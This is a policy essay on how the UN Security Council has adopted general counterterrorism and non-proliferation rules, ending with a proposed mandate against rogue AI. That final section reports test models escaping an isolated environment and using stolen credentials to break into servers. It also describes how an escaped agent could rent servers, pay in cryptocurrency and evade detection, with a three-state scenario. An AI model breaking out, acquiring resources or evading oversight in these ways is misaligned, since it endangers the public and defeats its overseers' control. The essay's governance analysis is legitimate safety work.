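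Saul has a stake in this, since the American draft would have removed references to his own post, but he is right that the opposition was small. The 140 votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because voting for the old text, from 2023, committed nobody to anything new. Egypt, Iran and Uruguay agreed that this text was better than none, but Egypt and Iran regretted that the Assembly had not considered several proposals from Islamic countries, and Uruguay complained of a lack of political will.

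### The statement of 11 September 2026

On the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the Council issued a presidential statement on terrorism, a text that all 15 members accept but that creates no legal duty. Security Council Report recorded an earlier one in December 2022, and the January 2025 statement on Africa was another, so Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which republishes a UN News report, is wrong to call the anniversary statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years.

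UN News also reported tense talks over references to specific groups and over new language on technology, but did not say who had objected. Xinhua's summary of the final text covers drones, the internet and other new technologies but names no group, so members may have settled the dispute over groups by leaving the names out.

The speeches showed some of the differences between governments. China's envoy criticised "selective counterterrorism measures and double standards" and asked the authorities in Syria and Afghanistan to act against the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, according to Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026). China had raised the same group when the Council took al-Sharaa off the 1267 list, and may well have wanted it mentioned in this text too. The envoy also called for more detailed rules on emerging technologies.

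Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the fight against terrorism must not become a hostage to geopolitical confrontation, and described growing difficulties in sharing information, coordinating agencies and giving legal assistance, according to RIA Novosti's *Небензя призвал не делать борьбу с терроризмом заложником геополитики* (2026). Resolution 1373 directs states to do all three. Russia has an interest in blaming others, but few people would dispute that Russian and Western police cooperate less than they did before the war in Ukraine.

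The American ambassador, Mike Walz, was more positive, saying that "condemning terrorism remains one of those few things we all do together" (Prokerala, *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, 2026).

The talks on the January 2025 statement show how the Council reaches that kind of unity. Security Council Report describes disputes on four subjects, and in each case members removed the disputed language or never put it in:

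- **Money for African Union peace operations:** France wanted stronger language and the United States wanted to mention a cap on UN funding. Russia opposed any reference to the subject.
- **Women and gender:** Britain, Denmark, Panama and Slovenia proposed several additions. Russia and others opposed them.
- **Extremism:** Russia wanted to drop the word "violent" from "violent extremism", which would have covered people who had hurt nobody. Other members refused, and the final text does not mention extremism at all.
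- **Causes of terrorism:** Russia proposed deleting a paragraph on resolving conflicts, ending foreign occupation and eradicating poverty. The United States threatened to dissociate itself from it.

Algeria, which wrote the draft, got the statement adopted in two weeks. A statement made this way includes only points nobody objects to, so it gives governments little guidance on the subjects they disagree about most.

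Pakistan, an elected member, has been pressing for larger changes. In January 2025 it tried and failed to add language on reviewing and ending sanctions. In November 2026 it again called for reforms to the Council's counterterrorism framework (Ali, 2026, *Pakistan urges UN Security Council to reform counterterrorism framework*).

### Reform before 2029

The next strategy review is due in 2029, and CTED's mandate expires in the first week of that year. Saul wants governments to begin preparing for the review much earlier and to have compromise wording ready before anyone circulates a draft. He would welcome a return to consensus, but not if it required weaker language on human rights.

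Just Security puts less weight on consensus, which it says led to no change in the last two reviews. It also thinks waiting until 2029 is too long, and proposes three changes that governments could press for when a new Secretary-General takes office in 2027. UNOCT should report on what its programmes achieve. The UN should routinely check all its counterterrorism projects for risks to human rights. Civil society groups should get better access to the people who design those projects, and protection from reprisals.

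The first proposal has the best chance. In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union also asked for better measurement of results, particularly at UNOCT, and for independent oversight. A government that complains about bloat, as the United States does, would find it awkward to oppose a demand for evidence. UNOCT's income from the UN's regular budget was small in 2017. It has since grown nearly seven-fold, according to Just Security, but the office has not demonstrated what its programmes accomplish. However, states left proposals of this kind out of both the 2023 and 2026 texts, and Saul warns that the UN's present framework for measuring UNOCT's results tends to count activities. The number of officials trained, for example, is little evidence of whether the training worked.

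The checks on human rights would probably do more to prevent harm, but they would also meet more resistance, because they could stop projects that donors want to fund or host governments want to receive. A Secretary-General could introduce them without a new Assembly resolution, because the existing strategy calls for such work. Just Security says that UNOCT has improved its practice when governments and civil society kept up the pressure. Most of that pressure would have to come from governments whose police benefit from the training, or from the states that pay for it.

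## When has the Council agreed on general rules, and when has the veto stopped it?

Since 2001 the Security Council has imposed general duties on all states only a handful of times, nearly always to fight terrorism. Any permanent member can veto such a resolution. After Resolution 1373, the main ones passed in 2002, 2004, 2014 and 2017, while other drafts stalled or failed in 2020 and 2024.

### Resolution 1540

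Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the most useful case because it covers dangerous materials and technology that companies, laboratories and universities also handle. Existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt mainly with governments and did little about private smugglers. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to close that gap. A few months later, the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan showed that such smuggling was already happening.

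The resolution gives every state three main duties:

- Give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them.
- Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use such weapons.
- Account for and guard related materials, police the borders, and control exports and goods in transit.

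A non-state actor is any person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. The resolution can therefore cover a company that sells centrifuge parts without a licence as well as a terrorist group.

The permanent members settled most of the text among themselves. Pakistan, then an elected member, complained that the five had negotiated for five months, while the rest of the Council had received a draft only a few weeks before the vote. Six governments outside the Council (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked for an open debate, which took place on 22 April. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), more than a quarter of the UN's members wanted to speak, so the president asked them to keep to four minutes each.

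Many speakers denied that the Council could legislate for all states. Pakistan also argued that the Council was the wrong body to oversee nuclear non-proliferation because five nuclear powers hold vetoes there. India asked who would "monitor the monitors", and complained that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries. It also said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament.

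South Africa pointed out that many of the materials have ordinary uses, so the controls could affect hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and farm research centres. Without an agreed list of controlled items, each state might draw up its own. A terrorist would also probably buy through a front company, so intelligence about the real buyer would help officials more than another list. The final text refers to the lists in existing treaties and arrangements and to national lists, which still leaves states a good deal of choice.

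Egypt and Malaysia spoke that afternoon, in the second part of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Egypt was surprised that the sponsors wanted a vote before the end of the month. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked the Council to take its time and to define terms such as "related materials". Malaysia also thought the Council could achieve its aim without Chapter VII.

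The main worry about Chapter VII was that it could be used to justify force. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier, citing older Council resolutions as authority. Musmeci reports that Cuba feared some power might treat the new text as advance permission to attack a state. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The sponsors kept Chapter VII but revised the draft three times and made other concessions.

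| Complaint | What the sponsors changed |
|---|---|
| The Council would dictate national laws | States pass the laws under their own procedures |
| States would have to follow treaties they had not joined | References to treaty duties apply only to the parties |
| States might have to answer for past smuggling | The word "henceforth" limits the text to later events |
| It was unclear which paragraphs were binding | The binding paragraphs stand together |
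| The monitoring committee had no clear lifespan | It would last no longer than two years |
| The text ignored disarmament | The preamble mentions it |
| China objected to a reference to interdiction, meaning the interception of suspect shipments | The sponsors deleted it |

The record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows that all fifteen members voted for the text on 28 April. Seven of them were sponsors: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sponsors needed only two more votes, as long as China did not veto the text, and could probably have won them without satisfying Pakistan.

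They had good reason to seek wider support anyway. France said in the debate that the text would have more impact if states outside the Council understood it. Ahrnens (2007), in *A Quest for Legitimacy*, a doctoral thesis on Resolutions 1373 and 1540, argues that powerful states find international law useful because other governments see it as more than the preferences of the strong, so powerful states have to work to maintain that perception. The effort brought results. The Philippines, which had told the open debate that "those who are bound should be heard" and had questioned the committee's mandate, became a sponsor six days later.

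But the vote left some disagreements unresolved. Immediately afterward, Pakistan announced that it would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites and share no information that might harm its security. The United States urged all countries to join its Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme for intercepting suspect shipments, although China had just had interdiction removed from the text. Brazil had voted in favour, but Ahrnens quotes its representative complaining in February 2006 about the Council's "legislative activity".

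### What states did about it

The committee was to last no more than two years, but in November 2022 the Council extended it to 30 November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022). Pakistan's concession therefore delayed a permanent monitoring body but did not prevent one.

The 1540 Committee's findings resemble those on Resolution 1373. In March 2022 it reported significant progress but also remaining gaps. It finished a comprehensive review later that year and, almost 19 years after the vote, still described full implementation as "a long-term task" (1540 Committee, 2023). States were supposed to send their first reports within six months of the vote. According to the United Nations, Mozambique became the 185th state to report while the review was under way. Eight members had still never reported.

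States have found the resolution hard to carry out partly because it requires so much. Wang notes that the committee's 2016 report covered 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the 193 UN members. A small country with no nuclear, chemical or biological industry may have little reason to prioritize most of them. Counting measures also shows only what a government has formally adopted, and gives little indication of whether a front company could still buy what it wants.

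### Peacekeepers and the International Criminal Court

The 2002 resolution was a different kind of success. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, came into being on 1 July that year. The United States had not joined and did not want the court to try Americans who served in UN missions. On 30 June it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia and made clear that other missions were at risk.

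Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, asking the court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers from states that had not joined it for a year. Wang lists 19 governments that had objected in an open debate on 10 July. Six of them sat on the Council (France, Guinea, Ireland, Mauritius, Mexico and Syria) and voted for the text two days later. They presumably thought losing peacekeeping missions would be worse.

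When the Council renewed the request in 2003, France, Germany and Syria abstained. In 2004 the United States gave up seeking a second renewal because it lacked the votes, and the exemption lapsed. A permanent member can push through an unpopular rule by threatening something the others value, but it has to make the threat again each time the rule expires.

### Foreign fighters, 2014 and 2017

The Council moved towards binding rules on foreign fighters in steps over about two months. It first expressed concern about them in a presidential statement in July 2014. On 15 August, in Resolution 2170, it appealed to states to stop them travelling and warned that it would sanction people who recruited or funded them. On 24 September, with President Barack Obama in the chair, all fifteen members voted for Resolution 2178, which ordered states to make such travel a crime.

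The Council took much of its 2001 resolution from an existing treaty. Musmeci points out that no treaty covered foreign fighters in 2014, so the Council created those duties from scratch. Governments still objected less than they had in 2004. Most wanted the power to stop their own citizens from joining Islamic State, and the 2014 resolution gave them a reason to take it.

The Council voted unanimously again in December 2017, for Resolution 2396 on fighters who were returning home or moving elsewhere. The resolution's most burdensome order concerned airline passenger data. Here the Council could build on guidelines that international aviation and customs bodies had published in 2006 and 2014, both of which Wang cites. The United States had demanded such data from airlines since the early 2000s, so the order required very little new work there, but far more in a poor country with an old border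 computer system.

### The American veto of August 2020

The Council had adopted counterterrorism resolutions unanimously for years when Indonesia proposed one on prosecuting foreign fighters, rehabilitating them and returning them to society. Indonesia circulated a first draft on 21 July 2020. Most of the wording came from the 2014 and 2017 resolutions, and no member opposed having a resolution on the subject.

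The dispute was about what to do with fighters and families held in Syria and Iraq. The United States and Russia wanted the draft to mention "repatriation", because they thought countries should take their own citizens back. The European members refused. Indonesia set members a deadline for objections three times, and a member objected each time. Russia objected first, because it disliked American proposals on evidence collected by soldiers, and the United States objected the other two times.

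On 31 August the United States vetoed the draft, and the other 14 members voted for it (Security Council Report, *S/2020/870*, 2020). Russia shared the American complaint about repatriation but still voted in favour. According to Security Council Report, the American ambassador, Kelly Craft, compared the other members' stance with their refusal two weeks earlier to support an American draft on the arms embargo against Iran. That draft had received two votes. Frustration over Iran may have contributed to the veto, though Washington also had a real objection to the text.

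The veto had little legal effect. The older resolutions stayed in force, and some members had doubted that the new one would add anything to them. But blocking a text that adds little also has little consequence, so a dispute over a single word was enough to stop this one despite unanimous support for its general aim.

### The delay over COVID-19

COVID-19 threatened every country, but the permanent members took months to agree even on an appeal to warring parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire on 23 March 2020 so that aid workers could fight the disease. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution supporting his call. The United States objected to any direct or indirect mention of the World Health Organization. China opposed an American proposal to mention states' commitments to transparency about the pandemic, according to *United Nations Security Council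 Resolution 2532*, a legal commentary on the resolution the Council eventually adopted.

On 1 July, the Council adopted a revised text that does not mention the WHO. The WHO had declared a pandemic 111 days earlier, according to the United Nations' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020). The UN Security Council's voting record, *Resolution 2532 (2020)* (2020), lists a unanimous vote by mail.

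Even then, the resolution imposed no general rules about disease. The Council demanded an end to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and called on all parties to pause, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal* (2020). A month later, Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) described the appeal as having "fallen flat".

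The Council had acted much more quickly on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which it declared a threat to peace in Resolution 2177 in September 2014. According to Wang, this came within a month of a joint request for help. COVID-19 was a far larger danger, but the Council called it only "likely to endanger" peace. The delay in 2020 probably had more to do with the United States and China blaming each other for the pandemic than with any doubt about the disease. Council members had no such dispute over Ebola.

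### Weapons in outer space, 2024

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia had developed a "troubling" anti-satellite capability but did not yet have a working weapon. The United States announced a draft resolution on 18 March, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*. President Vladimir Putin said Russia had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in space. The Arms Control Association warned that a nuclear explosion there would endanger more than 9,500 satellites.

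Japan and the United States wrote the draft, which mostly restated the treaty. It had 65 co-sponsors (Security Council Report, *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the Prevention of an Arms Race*, 2024). Russia, with China, proposed an amendment to cover all weapons in space. Council rules required a vote on the amendment before the main text (Security Council Report, *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space*, 2024). The amendment got seven votes, two short of the nine it needed.

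On 24 April Russia vetoed the draft, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*. Russia's ambassador, Nebenzya, called the text absurd and politicised, and later argued that its drafters had never explained what a restatement of existing duties would add. His objection to the wording is fair, but it does not explain why Russia needed to veto duties it had already accepted. The obvious explanation is that everyone knew the draft was a response to Russia.

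Russia then proposed its own text, which Belarus, China, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria co-sponsored, according to the UN Security Council (2024). UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* reports that on 20 May seven members voted for it, seven voted against and Switzerland abstained. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, but their votes did not count as vetoes because the draft fell short of the nine votes it needed.

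### What the successes share

The table compares these cases with Resolution 1373. The entries on cost are judgements based on the texts and the debates. Votes are listed in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Text | Trigger | Target | Cost to the permanent members | Timing | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | September 11 attacks | Terrorists and their backers | Low | 17 days after the attacks | 15–0–0 |
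| Resolution 1422 (2002) | Start of the International Criminal Court | The court's power over peacekeepers | Low, but awkward for Britain and France, which had joined the court | 12 days after the US vetoed a mission | 15–0–0 |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction | Non-state actors | Low, since they kept their own arsenals | 7 months after Bush's request | 15–0–0 |
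| Resolution 2178 (2014) | Travel to join Islamic State | Foreign fighters | Low | 40 days after the Council's first resolution on them | 15–0–0 |
| Resolution 2396 (2017) | Fighters returning or moving on | Suspected terrorists, through data on all air passengers | Moderate, and low for the US | 3 years after Resolution 2178 | 15–0–0 |
| Indonesian draft (2020) | Fighters held in Syria and Iraq | Returning fighters | Low in law, but a dispute over taking citizens back | 41 days after the first draft | 14–1–0, US veto |
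| Resolution 2532 (2020) | COVID-19 | Parties to armed conflicts | Low in law, but a dispute over blame | 111 days after the WHO declared a pandemic | 15–0–0 |
| US-Japanese draft (2024) | Russian anti-satellite weapon | All states, but Russia in practice | High for Russia | 37 days after the US announced it | 13–1–1, Russian veto |
| Russian draft (2024) | Defeat of Russia's amendment | All weapons in space | High for the US, which opposed such limits | 26 days after the Russian veto | 7–7–1 |

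The four lasting successes, not counting Resolution 1422, all targeted private people and groups that no permanent member wanted to defend. They required the permanent members to do little that they were not already doing, and none carried an automatic penalty. The United States wanted all four and led the work on them.

Resolution 1540 shows most clearly how much it mattered what a rule would require of the permanent members themselves. The five, all nuclear powers, agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction away from everyone else but accepted no new duty to give up their own. When other governments asked for more on disarmament, Britain warned that adding too many issues would "risk deadlock". The sponsors responded by adding a line on disarmament to the preamble.

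A recent attack makes agreement easier but is not essential. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 even though nobody had used a nuclear weapon or released a deadly germ in the preceding months, but it acted far more slowly than in 2001. A large danger does not guarantee agreement either. COVID-19 had killed about half a million people by July 2020, many times more than terrorists killed in any year when the Council legislated against them.

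Nine cases are too few to show which of these features mattered. All four lasting successes combined a private target, a light burden and American leadership, so it is unclear whether the Council would have acted with one of them missing. All the successes also came before 2018 and all the troubled cases from 2020 on, so worse relations between the permanent members might explain the pattern just as well as the content of the drafts does.

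The record of votes is also incomplete. Governments seldom bring a draft to a vote if they expect a veto, unless they want to embarrass the member that casts it. The permanent members must have abandoned some proposals for general rules in private talks, and counting those would make the Council look less willing to legislate than the table suggests.

### Is further expansion impossible?

Wang argues that changes in international politics have made it impossible for the Council to expand its legislative powers, and that its members learned caution from the reaction to Resolution 1540. The record partly supports this. The Council's last major order requiring all states to write new crimes into their laws was in March 2019. It has imposed no lasting duties of this kind on a new subject since Resolution 1540 in 2004, which Mexico warned at the time might set a precedent for other issues. The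 later orders all concerned terrorism.

By Musmeci's count, the Council legislated four times between 2014 and 2019, and its members still agreed on some general measures after that. In late 2022, months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they extended the 1540 committee for another ten years. That December they adopted the humanitarian exemption in Resolution 2664, a general rule that was easier to accept because it loosened existing duties and created no new crime.

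The recent failures are also poor tests of Wang's claim. Indonesia's draft mostly repeated earlier resolutions, the COVID-19 text dealt with ceasefires, and the American and Japanese draft mostly restated a treaty. No permanent member in these cases vetoed new binding duties aimed at a threat from private actors that all five feared. The Council looks unlikely to expand into a new field without unusual agreement between Washington, Beijing and Moscow, but these cases do not show that it is impossible.

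## What would a Council mandate against rogue AI have to contain?

A Council mandate against rogue AI could borrow much of its structure from Resolutions 1373 and 1540. Rogue AI here means an AI system acting outside the control of anyone responsible for it, in ways that cause or threaten serious harm. Governments cannot arrest or fine an AI system, so most of the mandate's requirements would have to apply to the companies that build AI models, rent out servers and transfer money.

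### Finding a threat to the peace

The Council would first have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39, even though no state or armed group had caused the harm. It could do so because, as Wilson points out in *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, the article requires neither an armed attack nor a dispute between states. He thinks such a finding would exceed the Council's powers only in extreme cases.

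The closest precedent is the Ebola resolution of 2014, since a virus has no aims and no government behind it. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin 2014) notes that the Council put its finding only in the preamble and took no enforcement action under Chapter VII. It questions the practical value of such action, partly because there were no particular "targets". The precedent therefore supports a finding about rogue AI, but not the orders that would follow. Rogue AI does offer targets of a kind, however, because it runs on computers that belong to someone and are usually in some state's territory.

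In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the test environment was supposed to be "highly isolated", but the models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the servers, apparently to get information for the task OpenAI had set them. The incident would be a weak basis for action under Chapter VII, because the reported break-in affected one company and OpenAI identified the models as its own.

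In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says AI systems have already broken in and broken out, but treats full escape as still hypothetical. The Council would have a much stronger case if a fully escaped system was running in several countries, had disabled hospitals or power supplies, and nobody responsible could stop it. Members would also want evidence that the loss of control was real, since a government could pass off its own cyberattack as an accident. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* says the question of how AI fits Article 39 remains underdeveloped.

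Even before anything like that happened, the Council could probably act legally on the general risk, as it did for terrorism in 2001 and for weapons of mass destruction in 2004. A good argument for acting early is that an escaped system might be impossible to stop. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Council in September 2026 of a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

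By 2001 governments had experienced decades of terrorist attacks, but they have no comparable record of escaped AI. A general finding of a threat to the peace would be easier to defend if it covered only the loss of control over systems able to do mass harm. If the Council declared AI itself a threat, it could later cite that finding to regulate almost any software.

### What each duty becomes

The table matches the main duties in Resolutions 1373 and 1540 with the nearest equivalent for rogue AI.

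| Existing duty | Equivalent for rogue AI | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop terrorist financing and freeze assets | Cut off payments and rented computing | Cloud companies, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Suppress recruitment | Stop the system from hiring people online | Online work platforms |
| Deny safe haven | Shut down the servers that host it | Data centres, police |
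| Warn other states of attacks | Report incidents quickly | Developers, hosts, national contact points |
| Make terrorist acts serious crimes | Make developers and operators liable | Legislatures, courts |
| Help with other states' criminal cases | Preserve and share server records | Hosts, prosecutors |
| Control borders | Protect model weights from theft | Developers |
| Account for weapons materials (1540) | Keep track of advanced AI chips | Chip makers, data centres |

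An escaped AI system needs money to rent servers, and cryptocurrency would let it pay without a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an AI able to acquire cryptocurrency can in effect acquire resources in general, and notes that researchers testing for self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Freezing an AI's funds would work differently from freezing a terrorist's account, because an AI can't legally own anything. The money would belong to whoever deployed the system or to the people it stole from, and the state would be holding it for them.

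Cutting off computing matters more than cutting off money, because a program can't run without servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and work platforms such as Upwork. Banks already run similar checks on their customers.

A mandate would have to define what a company must know before serving a rogue AI becomes illegal. The Security Council left this unclear in Resolution 1373, its 2001 ban on services to terrorists. Nearly every company renting a server to a rogue AI would think it had an ordinary customer. An official notice would solve this, because the company would then know what its customer was, and its duty to act would start at a definite time.

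Resolution 1373's duty to deny safe haven would become a duty to stop hosting rogue AI. The Taliban knew that bin Laden was in Afghanistan, but a government might not know that a rogue AI was running in a local data centre. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to detect one. Their interviewees most trusted monitoring traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, because an agent using such a model has to contact a provider for every step of its reasoning. An agent running its own copy on a private machine would leave fewer traces. Bollinger and colleagues also found that the companies now looking for AI safety risks are not the ones that can see traffic to the cloud providers, so a mandate would have to require the companies that can see it to share what they see.

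In 2001 the Council ordered states to give each other early warning but set no deadline and named no office to receive it. According to The Future Society, a think tank, California, New York and the EU now require AI incident reports, but the United States has no federal plan for responding to such incidents. A useful order would therefore cover both the report and what the recipient must do with it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) also calls for developers to report what their models can do and how many chips they have, and for governments to protect whistleblowers.

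Criminal law suits deliberate acts, such as releasing a system known to be dangerous or hiding an escape. Most developers who lost control of a model would have been careless at worst, so fines and damages would fit better. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, which is one argument for licensing developers in advance. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio urged the Council to support licensing.

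The border control duty would change most. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and adds that normal training already leaves many copies on different chips. Customs officers could do little to stop weights from crossing a border, so companies would have to secure them internally. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise advise governments to strengthen the protection of weights.

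Chips resemble the materials in Resolution 1540 much more closely. A few factories make virtually all advanced chips, most of those chips sit in large data centres, and future ones could carry devices that confirm their location. However, Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Chip tracking would therefore help more with detecting the training of a dangerous new model than with finding one that had already escaped.

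### An illustrative draft

The following paragraphs are an illustration, and no government has proposed them.

Acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council would determine that the loss of human control over AI systems able to cause mass casualties or disable essential services threatens international peace and security. The resolution would define a rogue AI as a system that nobody responsible for it can reliably stop or correct, and that has caused, or is about to cause, deaths, serious injuries or the prolonged loss of an essential service. A system would not qualify merely because of the content it produces or because its weights are public. All states would have to require companies to stop providing computing, hosting and payment services to a rogue AI within six hours of an official notice, and to preserve the evidence. They would have to give anyone who loses money or services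 as a result the reasons and an independent review within seven days, and respect human rights law in applying the whole resolution. Each state would also have to keep a contact point that answers at all hours, and warn every affected state and a UN expert team within 24 hours of a credible report. States would have to require developers of the most capable models to protect the weights from theft, test for loss of control before release, and report serious incidents. They would have to make it a serious crime to knowingly release, host or conceal a rogue AI, and make developers and operators liable for harm that their negligence causes. The Council would ask the Secretary-General to form the expert team, which would help states on request and publish a yearly assessment of each state's compliance, and would invite the General Assembly to fund it from the regular budget. The obligations on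 states would expire after three years unless the Council renewed them following an independent review.

The definition matters most, because Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism and governments took advantage of that. The definition here requires both a loss of control and serious harm that the AI has caused or is about to cause. A chatbot that insults a president would not qualify, nor would an AI that did exactly what a criminal told it to, because the criminal still controls it. Including harm that an AI is "about to cause" leaves room for abuse, but the Council could hardly require states to wait until people had died.

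Paragraph 4 does not specify how developers should test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council to "establish common standards" for testing, including for loss of control (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Without such standards, each government could accept whatever tests its own companies preferred.

An end date has a weakness: any permanent member could end these orders by vetoing a renewal, whereas without an end date a permanent member could use its veto to keep them in force. But Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so rules written around today's data centres would soon be out of date.

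The draft does not require routine identity checks on every cloud customer. Such checks would probably catch more rogue systems, but they would end anonymous hosting, which some journalists and dissidents depend on. They might also lead cloud companies to drop small customers in poor countries, much as banks have dropped charities. A duty that starts with an official notice affects fewer people, but it works only if someone has already spotted the problem.

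Publishing the assessments would avoid the secrecy of most CTED reports. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for AI safety to be independently verified rather than self-reported, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Funding the team from the UN's regular budget would spare it UNOCT's dependence on a few donors, but the General Assembly controls that budget, so the Council could only request the money.

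Governments could agree on much of this text in advance. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI because officials in a crisis have little time to negotiate from scratch. Unlike the drafters of Resolution 1373, the drafters of an AI mandate would have no existing treaty to copy from.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a published draft, is much more ambitious. It would have states ban the development of AI far more capable than people, and work that materially advances towards it. The illustration above would allow that development and deal mainly with a system that had escaped. If Barnett is right that containing a dangerous model is much harder than never training it, the narrower text omits the most effective measure to improve the chance of agreement.

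### One agent in three states

Suppose an AI agent, running on a stolen copy of a model, has rented servers in three states. It pays in cryptocurrency and has begun breaking into hospital networks. A hosting company in State A notices that one customer keeps opening new servers elsewhere. The company cannot reach any human behind the account and reports the case to State A's national contact point.

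| State | What it must do | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| A, home of the model's developer and a large cloud industry | Have the host save a copy of the agent and its records, ask the developer to identify the model, and prepare to cut the servers off | B, C and the expert team |
| B, with a capable cybersecurity agency | Find the servers from the addresses A sends, and have an exchange freeze the agent's cryptocurrency | A, C and the expert team, with the location of any further servers |
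| C, with one data centre and few specialists | Find the server and order the host to cut it off | A, B and the expert team, once it has done so |

All three should act at the same moment. If A cut off its servers first, the copies in B and C could rent replacements.

The response fails in state C. State A's warning reaches a general government mailbox on a Friday evening. The official who reads it finds that no law lets her order a company to cut off a paying customer. The company named in the warning is a reseller that does not own the machine and has no engineer on duty. By Monday the agent has rented servers in a fourth state. Jamaica allowed 35 days for obtaining documents for foreign prosecutors, which would be far too slow here.

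C could want to comply and still fail, as Samoa might have without the staff to enforce its new laws. It would need a model law, a contact point staffed at all hours, and outside experts who could help its data centre over the phone, all arranged in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants facing an AI crisis prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan made in advance. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

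The case would be easier if the agent were buying access to a model that a company in State A ran on its own servers. The company could cut off the agent's access, and all the copies would lose the model that does their reasoning. The case would be much harder if the agent had spread to personal computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that tracking down a rogue AI could then be impossible in practice.

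### Where the analogy with terrorism fails

Prison and sanctions work partly by deterring people. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to weigh threats as a human enemy would, so sanctions, legal liability and perhaps even force could fail to deter it. Cutting off its servers would still disable it, and criminal law would deter people who might release or hide such a system.

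Putting a rogue AI on a list like the 1267 list would be even less useful. A bank can check a customer's name and birth date, but an AI can open accounts under many names, and small changes to its weights would give each copy a different digital fingerprint. Investigators would have to look for suspicious behaviour instead, which produces more false alarms. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for agents that do far more than their task requires, but a badly configured commercial agent might do that too.

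Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Even if only the developer has a dangerous model, no state can prove to another that it has destroyed every copy, which is why Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The Council can order states to keep a bank account frozen, but it can't ensure that a model has been deleted. Controls would therefore do the most good before release, although a government would then have to restrict a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

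That would mean restraining lawful companies, and the leading ones are in powerful states. Resolution 1540 is a partial precedent, because private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were among the concerns behind it, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. But most of the firms it affects can comply and carry on with their main business, whereas an AI developer's main product may be the controlled item.

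In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to protect ordinary trade by affirming in the preamble to Resolution 1540 that non-proliferation should not hamper cooperation for peaceful purposes. A similar line on AI would help poorer states object to controls that shut them out of the technology, but it would not settle which models were too dangerous to share.

### Proposals to extend Resolution 1540 to AI

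Several writers have proposed bringing AI under Resolution 1540, but they are mainly concerned with weapons and with people who misuse AI.

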